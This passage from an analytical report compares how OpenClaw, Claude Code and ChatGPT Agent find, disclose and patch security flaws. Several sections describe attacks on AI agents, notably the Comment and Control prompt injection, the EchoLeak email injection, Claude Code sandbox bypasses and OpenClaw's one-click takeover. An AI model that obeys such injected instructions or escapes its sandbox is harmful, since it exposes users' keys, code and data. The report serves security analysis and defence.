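Attention to one project, PraisonAI, accounts for only part of the growth. When Costa left it out, advisories for AI tools still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects. With PraisonAI included, 71% of the AI advisories were high or critical, compared with 45% for other software, and about a third involved access control. Two mature packages, aiohttp and pypdf, had 55 advisories between them, but almost none were serious. Costa's employer sells a vulnerability database, but the explanation is plausible: developers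 released AI tools before they had worked out who should be allowed to do what. A buyer can therefore learn more from the type and severity of a project's advisories than from their number.

OpenClaw publishes advisories much less often than it did in February. It published 12 or 13 a day in the second half of that month, about five a day from March to mid-April, and four a day over the following month. The total then grew from 602 in mid-May to 647 on 27 August, or about three a week. Steinberger had already noticed fewer incoming reports by the end of April and credited the project's security work.

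That may be right, but there are other possible reasons. The maintainers had become stricter about what counted as a flaw, people looking for flaws that were easy to find may have moved on, and a project can keep an advisory private while it prepares a fix. Rescorla and Ozment had the same difficulty with older software.

### Sorting real reports from false ones

Most reports to OpenClaw never become advisories. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw site, Steinberger counted 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. They rejected reports marked critical most often, 95 out of 109. Some described the agent running commands, which is its purpose, or misuse by somebody who already has the access key.

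Steinberger is describing reports about his own software, and outsiders can't read the rejected ones to check. But other projects have had similar trouble. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received a flood of technical-sounding bug reports with nothing exploitable in them, which lead developer Daniel Stenberg called "death by a thousand slops." After this flood, the maintainers stopped paying for bug reports in January.

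Many bad reports describe real behaviour but misunderstand what the program is supposed to prevent. One maintainer quoted in *From the maintainers*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, says AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project." OpenClaw's maintainers responded by writing down their security model, so they can reject a report by pointing to a rule. Trail of Bits recommends the same in *Introducing Patch the Planet*. Its engineers found that models rate almost everything as critical unless a project's documents say otherwise.

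### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to give open-source maintainers reports they could act on. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask the maintainers where help would be most useful, then search the code with OpenAI's models. They reproduce each finding, remove false alarms and duplicates, and correct the severity before reporting anything. They also write fixes, which the maintainers can accept or refuse.

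In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, of which maintainers accepted 37. The aiohttp maintainers wrote and installed eight fixes of their own within hours. A later tally from Trail of Bits covers 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of them, and 1,376 had no patch yet. The engineers concluded that finding bugs had become the easy part of the work.

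AI was less reliable at fixing flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but in that test a skilled engineer still had to check the patches.

OpenAI's announcement also describes a flaw in the Firefox browser that several people had apparently found. OpenAI staff found it, and Mozilla fixed it two days before a hacking contest. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, presumably because at least some of them had been relying on that flaw. Rescorla's argument against searching for flaws holds only if such rediscovery is rare.

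Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw as part of the same programme. The engineers confirmed 24 flaws (2 high severity, 16 medium and 6 low), according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own post. Several flaws had similar causes. OpenClaw lost track of the limits on what an agent could do when a request passed through several steps, or it checked one resource and then used another. An agent could also keep working on a long task after its user had lost access. Releases 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed every flaw that the project considered actionable.

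Only 8% of these flaws were high severity, whereas a third of those in the ClawAudit benchmark and two-thirds of AISLE's findings were high or critical. OpenClaw may well have had fewer serious flaws left by the time of the audit. But Trail of Bits also corrects inflated severity ratings, so stricter grading could explain part of the difference.

This audit depended on more than public code. OpenAI, one of OpenClaw's largest donors, supplied the models and set up the programme, and a closed vendor could hire the same engineers. But because OpenClaw's code is public, anyone can audit it without asking permission, as AISLE did. AI companies now do this on a large scale. Anthropic's Claude, for example, flagged 493 issues in 25 open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*).

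### The Claude Code leak

Until 31 March 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code to the public only in the form that computers run. It then included the original source code in a release by mistake. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leak exposed about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The leak didn't include the Claude model's weights, and Anthropic said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Outsiders could now read how Claude Code handled input and enforced permissions, along with its developers' comments to each other.

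Within days of the source leak, the security company Adversa AI reported a flaw in Claude Code's permission rules. Users can list commands that Claude Code must never run. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*, the program stopped applying that list to unusually long chains of commands and asked for the user's approval instead. Someone who trusted the list might approve a command that it should have blocked. Anthropic's developers had added the limit because checking long chains froze the program, and a comment in the code shows that they considered asking the user a safe alternative. In Adversa's tests, the model refused some obviously malicious commands, but the permission rules failed whether or not it did.

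Anthropic patched the flaw on 6 April, five days after Adversa published it, according to the news site Claw Times. CSO Online's *Claude Code is still vulnerable to an attack Anthropic has already fixed* (2026) reported on 3 April that a fix already existed, and Claw Times reported that the fix had been in Anthropic's code for months.

Analysis of the leaked code also turned up three command injection flaws, according to the security site BeyondMachines. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) lists one of them as critical, although an attacker would first have to influence the program's authentication settings. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", according to a hostile commentary, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Black Eye Grows as External Commodity AI Exposes Vulns*. Anthropic may have reasoned much as OpenClaw's maintainers do when a report assumes the attacker already has privileged access.

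Four reported flaws in about a week suggest that readable code helps outsiders find them. But the number of people examining Claude Code must also have jumped when the news broke, and they might have found some of these flaws without the source. Comparing the flaws found per hour of research before and after 31 March would give an estimate of Anderson's L, the factor by which secrecy slows the search, but nobody seems to have logged those hours.

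Outsiders had found flaws in Claude Code before. An independent researcher reported a command injection flaw that Anthropic fixed in 2025, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025). This is an imperfect comparison, because Anthropic had also leaked an early version of the source in February 2025, as Nolan points out.

The leak can't show which kind of platform is safer in the long run, either. Outsiders had not been able to test the code with access to its source before, so they may have found flaws that years of public scrutiny would have removed. The leak also involved only one product, and nobody knows what attackers found in the code and kept secret.

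### What outsiders can test on a hosted product

Outsiders cannot examine the software behind a hosted agent such as ChatGPT Agent, but they can test whether it follows instructions hidden in a document or whether one account can reach another's files. Engineers at Trail of Bits showed that attackers could exploit the way several Google products, including Gemini's web version, shrink images.

For the paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers also attacked six running OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objected that the researchers had disabled guardrails and given the agents broad access without a sandbox, so the results didn't show what users get by default. On a hosted product, testers can't switch off the vendor's protections, so their results would be closer to what customers experience.

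Testing from outside finds some kinds of flaw much more easily than others. About half of OpenClaw's first 470 advisories concern the Gateway and the message channels, where outsiders can try sending something and watch the response. Most of the others involve command checking, tools and sandboxing, which a hosted product handles where outsiders can't see it. An outsider might notice that an agent had done something it shouldn't, but would have trouble telling whether a permission check was missing, ran too late or looked at the wrong file.

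That sort of question is much easier to answer with access to the code. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that maps an agent's code, works out how untrusted input could reach a dangerous operation, and then runs the agent to check whether the attack succeeds. The system confirmed 44 flaws in five open-source coding agents, taking about 40 minutes per agent on average, and 12 of the flaws have CVE numbers so far. It needs the source code, prompts and permission settings, so a vendor could use it on a closed product but outsiders couldn't.

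Vendors mostly don't disclose how much of this work they do or what they find. The Claude Code leak gave outsiders a brief look. Vidoc Security, which also sells security tools, pointed to a comment in the code explaining how the model might get around permission checks, and credited Anthropic with serious work on limiting the damage an agent could do. But somebody at Anthropic had apparently solved the problem with the permission rules months before an outsider published the flaw, and customers didn't get the fix until afterward. Even a full count of the flaws internal teams find would therefore overstate how well those teams protect users.

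OpenAI's researchers confirmed 34 flaws in the FreeBSD operating system and found five exploitable ones in part of the Chrome browser, but the announcement of these results gives no such figures for ChatGPT Agent. Buyers can read hundreds of advisories about OpenClaw, but for ChatGPT Agent they have to rely on what OpenAI chooses to publish and what outsiders can discover without the code.

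## How flaws are reported and made public

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately to the developers and publish it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The private period gives developers time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Publication then tells users what they were exposed to and what to do about it. OpenClaw has published hundreds of advisories, whereas Anthropic, Google and GitHub have each paid a researcher for a serious flaw in an agent without publishing an advisory or a CVE.

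### One report on three platforms

Suppose a researcher finds that the invoice agent will sometimes pay without approval because its permission check is faulty.

A researcher who finds a flaw in OpenClaw reports it privately to the maintainers, who compare it with their written security model. If a guard existed and failed, the flaw qualifies as a vulnerability. The maintainers then write a fix, release it and publish an advisory that names the affected versions. The flaw may also get a CVE number. GitHub's staff then review the advisory and link it to the right software package.

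Segal and colleagues explain that only reviewed advisories set off Dependabot alerts, the automatic warnings GitHub sends to projects using a vulnerable package. In a recent group of 12,951 advisories, the review came 19 days after publication on average, down from 35 days for those published between July 2022 and August 2025. Reviews are quicker when a project writes the advisory on its own GitHub page, and more projects now do that. Even so, people who rely on the alerts may hear of a flaw weeks after attackers could have read about it.

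Anthropic receives reports of flaws in Claude Code through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for software vendors. Anthropic ships the fix in an ordinary update and decides whether to publish an advisory. If it doesn't publish one, outsiders may never notice the flaw.

OpenAI would fix a flaw in ChatGPT Agent on its own servers, so every customer would get the fix at once. An advisory would still be useful to anyone whose agent paid invoices while the flaw was present, because they may already have lost money.

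| Step | What the user gets from it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Time for a repair before attackers know | Details leak, or an attacker finds the same flaw |
| Triage | Someone who accepts responsibility for the problem | The vendor closes the report as a duplicate, a known issue or intended behaviour |
| Fix | A version without the flaw | The repair blocks one form of the attack and leaves others |
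| Advisory | The affected versions, and what to check or change | The vendor edits a help page, or publishes nothing |
| CVE | A common name for the flaw | Nobody requests one, or it names a component that users don't recognise |
| Scanner alert | A list of the machines that need attention | The advisory is still waiting for review, or there is no installed copy to scan |

### Comment and Control

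In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published a prompt injection attack against three coding agents that developers connect to GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each agent read text that strangers can write, such as the title of a proposed code change, while it had access to its owner's passwords and keys (Guan, 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*). A stranger could use that text to make the agent reveal those keys on GitHub itself.

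Not every project that used these agents was at risk. By default, GitHub withholds such keys when the proposed change comes from an outsider's copy of the project, though some owners turn this protection off. The Copilot attack also required someone on the project to assign the agent a task without seeing the instructions hidden in it.

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the technique could steal more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test the other two agents.

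GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling it a known issue that its staff couldn't reproduce. Guan then reverse-engineered the agent's compressed code and found that GitHub had built a filter to keep the agent away from exactly these keys. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. Someone without the skill or patience to reverse-engineer the code would probably have failed to change GitHub's mind. If the code had been public, there would have been much less to dispute.

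| Agent | Code | Bounty | The vendor's response | CVE or advisory at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Public | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | Public | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | None |
| Copilot Agent | Closed | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict access | None |

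Two of the three components had public code. Guan's post cites the file in Anthropic's repository that contained the problem and the code change that addressed it. The vendors kept quiet about all three components, so their silence resulted from their policies and had little to do with the licence. Anyone could have read Anthropic's fix in its repository, but they would have had to come across it and work out its purpose.

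Without an advisory, users who had pinned a version had no reason to change it, and Guan told Lyons that "for sure" some users were in this position. Security teams that rely on scanners had no entry to search for. Copilot's customers had no version to update, since the agent runs on GitHub's servers, but they might have wanted to replace their keys. Guan recommends that they check tasks they had already given Copilot for hidden text. An advisory would normally include this kind of advice, but they had to get it from Guan's blog.

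Updating wouldn't have been enough. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle and would only need different wording, although he hadn't attempted a full bypass of the fix. Google's new instructions left the Gemini agent with the same tools as before, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The most useful advice a vendor could have given users was to keep the agent away from strangers' contributions. Anthropic's documentation now warns that the agent "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and recommends that a maintainer approve outside contributions before it runs. But people who had installed it earlier had little reason to read the instructions again.

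OpenClaw's maintainers might not have published all three. They reject reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses another guard. The Copilot attack would qualify because it defeated three of GitHub's protections. The Claude attack might not, since Anthropic had placed no limits on the agent's tools for the attack to bypass. OpenClaw's long list of advisories reflects a willingness to publish, but it has a similar gap because it leaves out prompt injections that bypass no other guard.

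### The follow-up in August

Four months later, researchers from the security company Novee presented similar attacks at the Black Hat conference. According to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026), a single message from a stranger on a project's GitHub page could compromise the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Attackers could, among other things, steal keys and, in the case of Claude Code, alter the project's code. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reported that the Gemini CLI flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.

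This time two of the flaws received CVEs, while OpenAI classed another as intended behaviour. So a vendor can assign a CVE to a flaw that attackers reach through prompt injection, at least when an identifiable part of the harness has failed. OpenAI's decision is harder to judge. Its agent is meant to run commands, and OpenClaw's maintainers reject many reports on the same ground. But users who didn't expect strangers to be able to give those commands would still want to know, and a vendor that considers the behaviour intended no longer has the usual reason to tell them.

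### Silent fixes in Claude Code

Comment and Control involved prompt injection, which vendors can say doesn't fit the usual procedure. Anthropic has also been quiet about ordinary programming mistakes.

Claude Code has a network sandbox that lets users list the sites the agent may contact. In its first months, the sandbox had two flaws. The strictest setting, which was meant to block all outgoing traffic, allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025. The other flaw let an attacker disguise a forbidden address as a permitted one, and had existed since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October. Combined with a prompt injection, this second flaw could have let an attacker send a user's passwords and source code anywhere on the internet.

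SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* gives Anthropic's account of the disguised-address flaw. The company's own staff found the flaw, put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. Guan accepts these dates but objects that the company published no advisory or CVE and didn't mention the flaw in the release notes.

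The blocked-traffic flaw did get a CVE, but Anthropic attached it to sandbox-runtime, a library inside Claude Code. Guan asked for one that named Claude Code. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library". This is a normal way to assign CVEs, and it works well when many programs share a library. But few Claude Code users would have recognised the library's name. A team that had chosen the strictest setting could have checked the CVE list daily and still missed that its sandbox had been off for five weeks.

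Anthropic told Lyons that "anyone can view" the repair in the public repository. I find this the weakest part of the defence, because a fix that is public but unannounced has the main disadvantage of open development without the usual benefit. An attacker who watches repositories for security fixes could have studied this one four days before customers could install it, while an ordinary customer would not have known it existed.

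Anthropic did publish an advisory about another sandbox escape in Claude Code, which GitLab's advisory database reproduces. In it, the company credits the person who reported the flaw, says that users with automatic updates already have the fix, and advises everyone else to install the latest version. Those few sentences cover most of what Guan was asking for. The two sandbox cases and this one all involve conventional flaws in a program that people install, so it's hard to see a rule that would explain why the company treated them differently.

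Guan told Lyons that vendors can reasonably differ on whether every case needs a CVE, "but the advisory is a must". He argues that users without a sandbox know they have no barrier, while users with a broken one rely on it and may give the agent access to things it would otherwise never have.

### The vendors' case

There are arguments for publishing less about flaws in hosted services. Every customer gets the fix as soon as the vendor repairs the service, so a public notice may alarm people more than it helps them. A CVE also wouldn't help anyone find unpatched copies, because none are left.

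Prompt injection also fits the format badly. If the cause is that a language model can't reliably tell instructions from data, every version is affected, and a scanner would flag the product forever. GitHub made roughly this argument when it called the Copilot problem "a previously identified architectural limitation". The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* accepts that there is no established way to disclose such flaws, but argues that this doesn't excuse saying nothing.

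Neither argument rules out a CVE, however. The CVE programme accepts flaws in hosted services and has a tag for flaws that exist only in such services. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might later follow them and leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, although vendors often don't disclose prompt injections or flaws in hosted products.

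GitHub belongs to Microsoft, but the Copilot Agent flaw still had no CVE ten months later. Microsoft's policy covers critical flaws, and GitHub had said this one posed no significant security risk before it reopened the report. Customers of the two Copilots therefore received quite different amounts of information because of how the flaw had been graded.

Even after a vendor fixes a flaw in a hosted service, customers need a notice to check whether anyone used the flaw against them before the fix, because only the vendor knows which weeks to look at. When an agent has access to a bank account or a mailbox, I think this is a stronger reason to publish than helping users find old copies of the software.

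### When the repair gives the flaw away

Open projects have the opposite difficulty, because attackers can work back from a public fix to the flaw it repairs.

WordPress, the open-source program behind a large share of the world's websites, received an emergency patch on Friday 17 July 2026 for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard installation without a password. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Most administrators hadn't read the advisory by then.

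*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws paired with working attacks. The median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023, and to zero in 2025. The analysis covers only flaws for which an attack exists, so a typical flaw is less dangerous than these figures suggest. By the end of the period, 54% of the attacks existed on or before the day of disclosure, and hiding the details of a repair would not have prevented those.

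A project can reduce the risk by privately sharing the fix in advance with the companies that distribute its software, under an embargo, which is an agreement that nobody publishes before a set time. The October 2026 emergency involving PHP, the programming language that WordPress and many other websites use, showed how fragile embargoes have become. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

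The events ran as follows:

- **2024:** An outside audit turned up one of the two flaws. The security team couldn't agree on a repair.
- **August 2026:** A review involving AI companies drew serious attention to both flaws.
- **16 October:** A researcher told Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the problem itself that night.
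- **17 October:** Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit it.
- **19 and 20 October:** News began to leak, and the PHP project moved its release forward by a day.
- **21 October, 07:41 UTC:** Chainguard published repaired builds of PHP.
- **21 October, 14:00 UTC:** The PHP project and its distributors made their coordinated release.
- **23 October:** The project published an advisory about a third, lesser flaw, before it had released a fix.

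Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, attributes the delay after 2024 to the risk that any available repair would break other people's software and to the lack of a known way to use the flaw to run code. The security team also worked by consensus, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy with other things. Secrecy and openness had little to do with the delay. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the foundation now wants the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work.

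Once an audit had produced a working attack, the PHP project needed help from many people, because it publishes source code and most users get PHP from somebody else, such as Debian, Red Hat or the makers of ready-built server images. Nearly 100 vendors were working to the embargo. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, explains that not rushing the release let the team help repair versions it no longer supports. It also gave Cloudflare and similar companies time to prepare filters to protect websites whose owners were slow to update.

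But each additional company told about a flaw makes a leak more likely. The AI models that helped find the flaws also made hints about them more useful. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, wrote that the company found the same problem in one night with a leading AI model and a basic prompt. Chainguard already knew that something serious was coming in PHP, which must have helped, but an attacker who heard the rumour could have tried the same thing.

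Lorenc gave this as one reason for publishing early, along with the leaks and reports that attackers were already using the flaws. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board, replied that the reports showed only people probing and failing. Amazon's record doesn't show which account is right, because *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes an attempt, which is consistent with both.

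Chainguard gained a little over six hours for people who use its builds. Everyone else spent those hours without a fix while attackers could examine a repaired copy to work out the flaw. Barnes thinks this was the wrong decision because somebody is always probing, so no embargo would survive if probing were reason enough to break it. I agree, based on the facts Barnes gives, but the case for waiting weakens once a flaw is so easy to find that an embargo mostly keeps it from defenders. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attackers became active on a large scale soon after the official release.

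An advisory can be worth publishing even when there is no complete fix. The foundation said the lesser PHP flaw needs "a very unlikely combination" of settings, and *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the repair would wait for a routine release. The foundation still told users about the flaw and named a setting they could switch off in the meantime. In the case of Comment and Control, Anthropic had a similar stopgap for its code-review agent and could have announced it in the same way. The stopgap was to require a maintainer to approve outside contributions.

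OpenClaw publishes a package that users install directly, so its distribution chain is shorter than PHP's and it needs to trust fewer outsiders with an unreleased fix. That may change as companies build on it. Kilo hosts OpenClaw for customers and Microsoft has built a product around it, so both have good reason to want advance warning.

### Bounties and published policies

Bounties are payments to people who report flaws. The three for Comment and Control bore little relation to severity, since Anthropic paid the least for a flaw it had itself scored 9.4 out of 10. As far as the record shows, the payments didn't require researchers to stay silent. Anthropic says in its bounty policy that it fully supports researchers' right to publish, and Guan did publish. The vendors chose not to tell their customers, but the payments didn't stop others from doing so.

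Anthropic's reporting rules also divide problems in a way that suits agents poorly. Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, at a separate address from reports about its computer systems. A prompt injection that steals a key involves both the model's behaviour and the permissions the harness gave it, so either team could reasonably think the other should handle the report.

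Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a stricter timetable for flaws the company finds in other people's software, but doesn't cover flaws in its own products. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline expires. The policy is sensible, but it depends on users knowing during those 30 days that a patch exists.

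Open projects rarely have much money for bounties, and curl stopped paying them after the flood of bad reports. Outside sponsors have partly filled the gap. The security firm Calif found the PHP flaws in an audit under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. PHP could respond quickly because the foundation pays several core developers to work full time, and they dropped everything else. Dusch said they had to repair every place with the same mistake, since missing one would have meant another emergency release. A volunteer project that received an equally good report might have nobody free to do that work.

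### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU, now requires some disclosure. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the reporting duty in Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

When a manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act also requires it to inform affected users. A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated generally doesn't have to be reported, so the Act wouldn't have required a report on Comment and Control or the Claude Code sandbox unless an attacker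 had exploited them.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that this trigger is already out of date because, if AI tools probe every product all the time, exploitation is no longer a distinct event that someone can report. His proposed remedy is more AI security tools, which his company, Alias Robotics, works on. Still, the argument over PHP partly supports him, because it's hard to say when a 24-hour clock would have started. Amazon saw an attempt on 17 October, Lorenc says that several vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use by the night of the 20th, and the foundation said on the 21st that it had found no functional exploit.

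The duties due in December 2027 may matter more for silent fixes, because manufacturers will have to run a coordinated disclosure process and publish information about the flaws they have fixed. If Anthropic sells Claude Code in the EU then, it would struggle to justify fixing a sandbox flaw without telling users. The Act may not cover agents that exist only as an online service, such as those customers reach through a browser, because it applies to products and the remote processing they need to work.

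The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations that give long-term support to open software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. The PHP Foundation and the OpenClaw Foundation both look like candidates. Under Article 24, stewards must keep a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, so far as they are involved in development, report exploited flaws. They don't face the Act's fines. Article 14 already applies, but Article 24 isn't among the provisions that took effect early, so on a plain reading stewards have until December 2027. However, a company that sells a product built on OpenClaw is a manufacturer in its own right, and has had to report exploited flaws in that product since September, including those in code it didn't write.

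## From a released fix to an installed fix

A manufacturer can meet every one of these legal deadlines and still leave most of its users exposed, because a fix doesn't protect them until it is installed. Developers usually quote their "time to patch", which ends when they release the fix, but the fixed version may not be running on a user's machine until months later.

### Four steps to a running fix

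A user stays exposed to a known flaw until developers write and release a fix and the user then learns of it and installs it.

| Step | OpenClaw | Claude Code | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | Maintainers or any outside contributor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Releasing it | A new version about every two days in the project's first 230 days | A new version about every day in May 2026 | OpenAI changes its own servers |
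| Learning of it | Advisories and release notes; scanner alerts can come weeks later | Often only a line in the list of changes | The fix works whether or not the user hears of it |
| Installing it | The user runs a command; the automatic updater is off by default | Automatic by default | Nothing to install |

Neither open nor closed projects reliably write fixes faster. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed one of their worst flaws within days in January 2026, when the project had almost no paid staff. PHP's code is also public, but its developers took about two years to fix one of theirs. How hard the repair is and whether anyone is free to do it seem to matter more.

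Developers of both open and closed platforms can also be slow to release a finished fix, as Anthropic reportedly was with Claude Code's permission rules. Platforms differ most in the last step, installing the fix, and those differences depend on who controls the update channel.

### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example, suppose two groups each have 100,000 installations with a flaw on the day the fix comes out. In the fast group, half of the remaining unpatched copies update every day, and in the slow group, half update every 30 days. If h is that halving time in days, a group still has 100,000 × 2^(−t/h) exposed copies after t days. The copies in a group are exposed for a combined 100,000 × h / ln 2 days.

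| | Half update every day | Half update every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Still exposed after 20 hours | 56% | 98% |
| Still exposed after 7 days | 0.8% | 85% |
| Total exposure in installation-days | About 144,000 | About 4.3 million |

On average, a copy gets the fix about 35 hours after release in the fast group and 43 days after release in the slow one. A vendor that hosts its agent updates all 100,000 customers at once, so it could take up to 43 days longer to write the fix without exposing its customers for more total time than the slow group, but only about 35 hours longer to match the fast group.

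This comparison treats all days as equally dangerous, which probably understates the advantage of hosting. The slow group's 43 days come after the fix is public, when anyone can work out what it repaired, whereas attackers may not yet know about the flaw during the hosted vendor's extra days.

Real users don't update this smoothly, and some never do. If 10% of the copies never update, they add 10,000 installation-days every day. After seven months that comes to about 2.1 million, or roughly fifteen times the fast group's total.

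### How soon attackers arrive

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. On 17 March 2026 the project published an advisory about CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. The security company Sysdig put decoy servers online within hours. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the first attack came about 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published a working attack by then, but the advisory was detailed enough for attackers to build one. Over 48 hours Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses, four of which probably belonged to one operator. The most advanced attacker then collected passwords and keys.

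The median organisation takes about 20 days to install a patch, according to Sysdig. If Langflow's users had followed that pattern, about 97% of them would still have been exposed when the first attack began.

Even users who updated immediately could have installed the wrong version. SecurityWeek's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* reported that version 1.8.1, released on 17 March, contained the fix. But VPNCentral's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* reported that the project's own advisory listed 1.8.1 as affected and 1.9.0 as fixed. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* recommended a development build, 1.9.0.dev8 or later. The advisory is the best authority, so anyone who relied on SecurityWeek's report may have updated and remained exposed.

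PraisonAI's users had even less time. On 11 May GitHub published an advisory about an older PraisonAI server program that required no password by default. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, reports that a scanner looking for this specific flaw reached Sysdig's decoys 3 hours and 44 minutes later. It confirmed the flaw but left without running any agents, which Clark takes to be a first pass to compile a list of targets.

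Clark also says that the newest release in Python's package registry was still vulnerable when the advisory appeared. If so, users had no fixed release to install at that moment. The length of the interval Clark reports is uncertain. The entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) shows that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had already assessed the flaw on 8 May, so some details may have been available three days before Clark started counting.

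Events moved much more slowly with Flowise, another open-source agent builder. In September 2025 its developers released version 3.0.6, which fixed a flaw that let attackers run code on the server and read its files. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. The security company VulnCheck saw the first attacks in April 2026 and found 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

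SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* says it is unclear how many of those servers run a vulnerable version, so the evidence doesn't support treating them all as unpatched, as Münch does in *The Disclosure Vacuum Is a Remediation Vacuum in Disguise*. Flowise's advisory also says an attacker needs an access token, so not everyone who can reach a vulnerable server can exploit it.

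Münch's main argument holds up better. The Flowise flaw had a CVE, an advisory and a fix, but users still had to install the fix. Many of these tools belong to people who built a quick prototype and don't think of themselves as responsible for its security. Münch has a commercial interest in the argument, since his company, Mondoo, sells help with installing fixes, but half a year was plenty of time to update Flowise. The argument applies less well to Langflow and PraisonAI, because attackers targeted them before a careful company could have tested a new release. It doesn't apply at all to flaws without an advisory.

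### OpenClaw's one-click takeover flaw

In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found that a malicious web page could take over a user's OpenClaw agent after a single click. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, exposed the token that protects the Gateway. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that an attacker could then turn off the agent's requests for confirmation, escape the sandbox and run commands on the host computer.

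The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, and the first public description appeared on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). Users had about five days to update before the details came out, so the fix was a success when judged by time to patch.

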